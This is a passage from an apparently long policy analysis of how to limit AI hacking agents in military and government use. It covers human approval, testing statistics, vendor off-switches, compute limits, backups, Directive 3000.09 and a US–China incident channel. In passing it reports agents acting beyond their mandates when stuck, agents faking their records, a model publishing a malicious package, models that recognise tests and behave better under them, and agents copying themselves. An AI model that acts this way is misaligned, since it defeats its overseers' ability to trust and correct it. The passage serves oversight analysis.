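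Even a fairly unreliable reviewer reduces the risk considerably. At AISI's average failure rate, the chance that at least one of 50 independent runs goes out of scope is 98.6%. A reviewer who stops nine in ten such runs would cut the chance that any gets through to about 34%. This assumes that the reviewer has time to read the record and that the agent has not faked the record, as some of OpenAI's agents have.

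Human approval works best when waiting does no harm. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in force since September 2026, that treats AI-written code as unverified. A person must review and approve any change that AI makes to functions critical to safety or security. A programmer can spend a day on the review because the old code keeps running.

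The Pentagon is planning for less human approval in targeting. It revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and Bloomberg obtained a copy of the unpublished document, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes people as initiating actions today and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, because the official was describing current practice rather than the future systems the doctrine foresees. However, the official did not say which decisions are critical.

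### Why testing a general model gives weaker assurance

A program with seven on-or-off functions has 128 possible settings, and a small team can test them all. Testers of a general agent cannot try every situation or list every response, so they have to test a sample.

A sample can support a claim about how often the agent fails. If runs are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 clean runs, because an agent that failed at that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. A command that launched 50 agents a day would make 18,250 runs a year, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 18 failures a year. Showing with the same confidence that the command should expect fewer than one failure a year would take about 55,000 clean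 runs.

That many runs is expensive but feasible, since Anthropic had 141,006 to search through in July. The bigger difficulty is that the calculation treats the tests as a random sample of real use, and nobody can draw a random sample of the foreign networks an agent will enter next year. An opponent can also choose what the agent sees, for instance by leaving a file of misleading instructions on a server. A failure that occurs once in a million random tests could then occur every time.

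Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Mythos 5, however, mistook the real internet for a simulation. An agent that behaves well only because it recognises a test would score better than it deserves, and repeating the test would not correct the error.

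The Pentagon's policy is to adopt new models within 30 days of release. To complete 55,000 test runs in that time, testers would have to make about 1,800 a day. President Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, requires agencies to test AI systems for security and reliability, according to LexBlog's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). But Hegseth's strategy had already set up a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law.

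Testing is still worth the money, although it cannot rule out failures that nobody has seen. Testing in the summer of 2026 revealed that capable agents act outside their mandates when they are stuck, and developers can fix a problem once they know about it.

### Who runs the model, and on what computers

A developer that hosts a model can monitor how people use it and cut off their access, whatever the task, as Anthropic did to GTG-1002. This can stop an attack in progress, but it does nothing against someone who has a copy of an open-weight model, and users of ARTEX can switch to another model.

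NSPM-11 largely removes this limit from the American government's own agents. LexBlog quotes a requirement for contract terms ensuring that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarizes the rule as barring vendors from doing so without federal approval. That would be less strict, because a company could keep an off-switch and use it with permission. Under the stricter wording, it is hard to see how OpenAI could keep software on the Pentagon's networks that blocks a commander's request.

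The day before Trump's memorandum, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, urged developers to be "careful and thoughtful" about models that people could turn into weapons, such as Mythos (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). His advice is consistent with the memorandum if developers should guard their models against everyone except the government. But an agent that strays during an authorised operation must also be stopped, and the developer may be the first to recognise what has gone wrong.

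Computing power limits an agent that tries to copy itself, even when no developer is watching. A one-terabyte model needs about a terabyte of fast memory to run. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so each copy would need a machine with eight of them. Few hospitals or ministries own such a machine, and the owner would probably notice if it were suddenly busy. This limit doesn't apply to an agent that calls a hosted model or writes an ordinary worm.

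### Detection and recovery

Defenders can limit the harm. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package quickly, which is probably why the package ran on only 15 systems. Noisy agents such as ARTEX's are easier to spot, but some of Storm-0940's intrusions took less than three hours, so a security team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop them.

Recovery matters most when detection fails. After NotPetya, the shipping company Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days. According to WIRED's account of the attack, the recovery nearly failed. The many servers that recorded which users and machines belonged to Maersk's network copied their data to one another, so the worm destroyed nearly all of them together. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. A company can get the same protection by keeping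 a backup offline and practising how to restore it.

Offline backups let an organisation restore data whether it was destroyed by a worm, an agent or an employee's mistake, but they can't undo the theft of confidential files. An agent that slowly alters records may also corrupt several generations of backups before anyone notices. Maersk could hire outside help after the NotPetya attack in 2017, but if thousands of companies were attacked in the same week, they would compete for the same specialists.

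### Directive 3000.09 and legal review

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A former official whose office worked on the revision recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon thought the department had prohibited killer robots, while campaigners outside seemed to think it was stockpiling them.

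The directive requires anyone in the department who proposes an autonomous weapon to pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. It does not ban these weapons or require a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review.

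The directive exempts cyberspace capabilities from its review. ECHOTRIBBLE could therefore search for a target, choose it and permanently disable it without that review. The exemption was easier to defend in 2012, when attackers wrote each step of a cyber weapon in advance. Agent Network falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because it proposes targets and a commander orders the strike.

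In NSPM-11, Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. No updated text is publicly known. CSIS proposes treating the whole software-driven kill chain as a weapon system, which could bring something like Agent Network under review. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) favors updating the existing definitions instead. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress fear the administration will use the revision to weaken safety protocols and human input. Ending the cyber exemption would be the most important change for hacking agents.

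Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

The obligation to conduct a legal review applies to general and narrow weapons alike. Among other things, lawyers have to decide whether operators can direct the weapon at a specific military target. Stuxnet checked for particular frequency converters, which would have helped it pass, while NotPetya had no comparable check. To review an agent, lawyers need to know how often it attacks the wrong target, so their review can be no more reliable than the tests that measure this. An agent built for spying might not count as a weapon, even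 though it could delete files on its next mission.

Replacing the model can also make a legal review out of date. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September covers only counter-drone weapons, but it shows how the department is speeding up legal and safety reviews. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. A similar rule for agents would be reasonable only if a new language model always counted as a material change.

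### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for the United States and China to communicate about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel might keep the victim of an accident from mistaking it for an attack, but it would not prevent the accident.

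In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were still establishing the channel and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government is publicly known to have used it.

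Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a warning would likely follow if an agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

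Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents. Even then, a government could not give a warning until the company had discovered the incident, which took OpenAI ten days in the Hugging Face case. Warning about secret operations is harder still, because a government would have to admit to spying to explain that its agent had attacked the wrong network.

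Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, without mentioning military operations.

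The reported agreement is broader than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. ECHOTRIBBLE could probably comply without design changes, since a person would launch the agent and few officials would call one network intrusion a major military operation.

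### Which limits survive more capable models

For an agent with three harmless tools, access controls can replace the old list of actions, and the third step of the argument fails. For an agent that has to break into unfamiliar networks, the step mostly holds, because each limit lowers the risk without putting a ceiling on the harm. The limits also differ in how much a better model weakens them. From the most durable to the least, a reasonable order is:

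1. **Recovery.** A more capable agent can't erase a disconnected backup any more easily than a worm can. Larger attacks would make recovery slower and more expensive, but most of the preparation would still be useful.
2. **Access.** Better models will find more flaws in the software that enforces permissions. Defenders can use the same models to find those flaws first, and they can remove some connections entirely.
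3. **Supply and computing power.** The most capable models will probably keep needing large machines that somebody has to pay for. The protection is temporary for any given level of skill, because developers keep fitting that skill into smaller models and publishing some of them.
4. **Detection.** Today's agents are noisy partly because their operators don't mind. The Army already wants quiet ones, and a more skilful agent could look more like an ordinary employee.
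5. **Human approval.** As models make fewer mistakes, reviewers have less reason to look closely. The remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to see and to come with better explanations.
6. **Testing.** Each new ability adds behaviour to sample, and a model that is better at recognising tests makes every clean result less informative.
7. **Rules.** Governments can keep a rule in force however capable the models become. But legal reviews depend on testing, the Shenzhen understanding depends on human approval, and the main American directive exempts the cyber agents that most need a limit.
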